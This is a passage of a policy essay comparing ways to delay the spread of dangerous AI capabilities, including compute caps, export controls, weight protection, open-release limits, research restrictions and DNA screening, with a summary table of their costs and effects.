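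In Gan's two-country model, described earlier, growing compute makes monitoring too expensive after about 19 months of a pause. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts 60 months. Gan's costs are illustrative, so the comparison doesn't prove that the deal would fail, but the deal would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or larger gains from cooperation than the model assumes.

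Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness about research but objects that the plan lacks decision procedures. The plan describes in great detail how each country could see what the other was doing, but gives much less detail about how the two would settle a disagreement over what to allow.

### What scale-dependence implies for the two plans

Forethought argues that the evidence on scale-dependent methods favours a hard cap over the combination in *AI 2040*. If most of the important methods help mainly in large training runs, progress at fixed compute is slower than the usual estimates imply. Forethought calculated the 1.9× in the first row of the table for a developer who stays at 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the cap in the example would last almost eleven years instead of six, which would reduce the need for a ban on research.

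Progress in methods is hard to slow while compute grows, because researchers are more likely to notice a method whose advantage grows with scale when they test it in a larger run. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. By then, even a badly built one would beat the older design by perhaps 100×, so somebody would soon notice it. Larger runs also let researchers test methods that nobody could have tested before.

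The direction of this argument seems right, but the eleven-year figure is doubtful because the 1.9× figure leaves out much of what helps followers catch up, such as better data and distillation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their runs were getting larger. Under a cap, they would look for methods that worked within it.

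A limit on the total supply of chips might slow that search. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how quickly researchers discover methods as depending on how much compute they have for experiments. A cap on the size of individual training runs would do less, since a company could still run thousands of small experiments.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*'s launch, one contributor preferred a version that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets research continue at whatever pace the remaining compute allows. He guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The approach avoids both the stock of idle chips that worries Davidson and a ban on ideas.

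Another participant opposed the plan's openness and wanted security clearances for advanced AI research and criminal penalties for sharing it. One of the plan's creators replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared. Making every new method public would also spread capabilities faster, because a small group with enough compute could use each method as soon as the leader could. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that secrecy could slow small developers substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stopped completely. *AI 2040* gives up that delay in return for more scrutiny of the leading developers.

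### Whether AI has an equivalent of uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of AI chips to enriched uranium is fairly good for frontier training today, because a terrorist group can't build a chip factory in secret. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

The comparison with uranium is poor for a finished model, which people can copy at almost no cost. It also gets worse for training as methods improve, because the compute needed for a given capability shrinks while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't. Toner therefore prefers to prepare defences. Chips are a bottleneck for the first few years after a capability appears, then gradually stop being one.

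Enforcement would then have to extend from data centres to universities and small companies, and eventually to people's homes. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary computers would become dangerous if the trend continued. They don't know whether anyone could monitor these computers, and they say it would be morally undesirable to try. They propose stopping the research before that point, which would mean monitoring researchers instead of computers.

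They also argue that having no treaty would be worse for liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a strong reply for someone who thinks superintelligence is close and that its builders could control it. It is a much weaker justification for giving the same powers to a government that is mainly worried about hackers, since the inspections and interviews would be just as intrusive but would prevent a smaller danger.

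### Controlling the physical inputs

Governments can also restrict what an attacker needs besides AI, for instance through screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for safeguards on AI. Screening reduces p, the probability that a group with an AI model uses it to cause a catastrophe, but doesn't delay when the group gets the model.

In the earlier example, a tenfold cut in access to materials reduced the yearly risk from 47% to 6%. To get the same reduction by keeping actors away from the model, a government would have to delay them by about 17 months, and the benefit would end with the delay. Screening doesn't lose its effect in the same way as AI gets cheaper, though a capable model might help an attacker find a supplier that doesn't screen or a substitute for a restricted material.

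### Comparing the levers

The times in the next table come from the worked examples, mostly with g between 3 and 16, so they are useful for comparing the levers but are not forecasts.

| Lever | What it changes | Time it might buy | Cost in openness and liberty | Without a single leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and chip tracking | Price of compute, access to better chips | 5 to 12 months if the cost triples | Licences and inspections, which reach smaller owners over time | Works if the chip-making countries cooperate |
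| Protecting weights | Theft | Until an equal open model appears, recently about 5 months | Secrecy and vetting of staff | Every leading developer has to do it |
| Limits on open release | Downloads | 15 to 35 months when g is 16 | Outsiders can't study, adapt or run the model themselves | Fails if one capable developer refuses |
| Cap on training compute | The most compute anyone may use | 2.5 to 6 years | Society gives up better models, and governments watch data centres | Needs the United States and China, then nearly everyone |
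| Limits on research or publication | Growth of algorithmic efficiency (a) | Doubles the wait if g falls from 16 to 4 | Restricts what scientists may study and say | Needs every country with capable researchers |
| Control of physical inputs | Probability of harm (p) | None, but it lowers the risk | Checks on buyers of certain materials | Countries can start alone, but gaps remain |

The measures that would delay the spread longest need the most cooperation, though a leader could protect its weights and keep its methods secret on its own. Scher and Thiergart think that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security, it could control frontier development through domestic law alone, at least for a while. Open models that catch up within months make this much harder, because the leader's government has no authority over the foreign companies that publish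 them.

For biological weapons, it makes sense to start with screening and a narrow limit on releasing dangerous models, because both leave most research unaffected and would still be useful if costs fall faster than expected. Hacking doesn't depend on materials that can be controlled, and a release limit that covered it would also restrict most models that are good at programming. Export controls could delay the spread of hacking capabilities by a few months, which is enough time to install software patches but not to rebuild old systems.

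A cap with research limits is hard to justify for either threat alone, given its downsides. The case for it depends on the danger of AI systems that nobody can control. A few months of delay might do very little to reduce that danger, and no one knows how many years would be enough.
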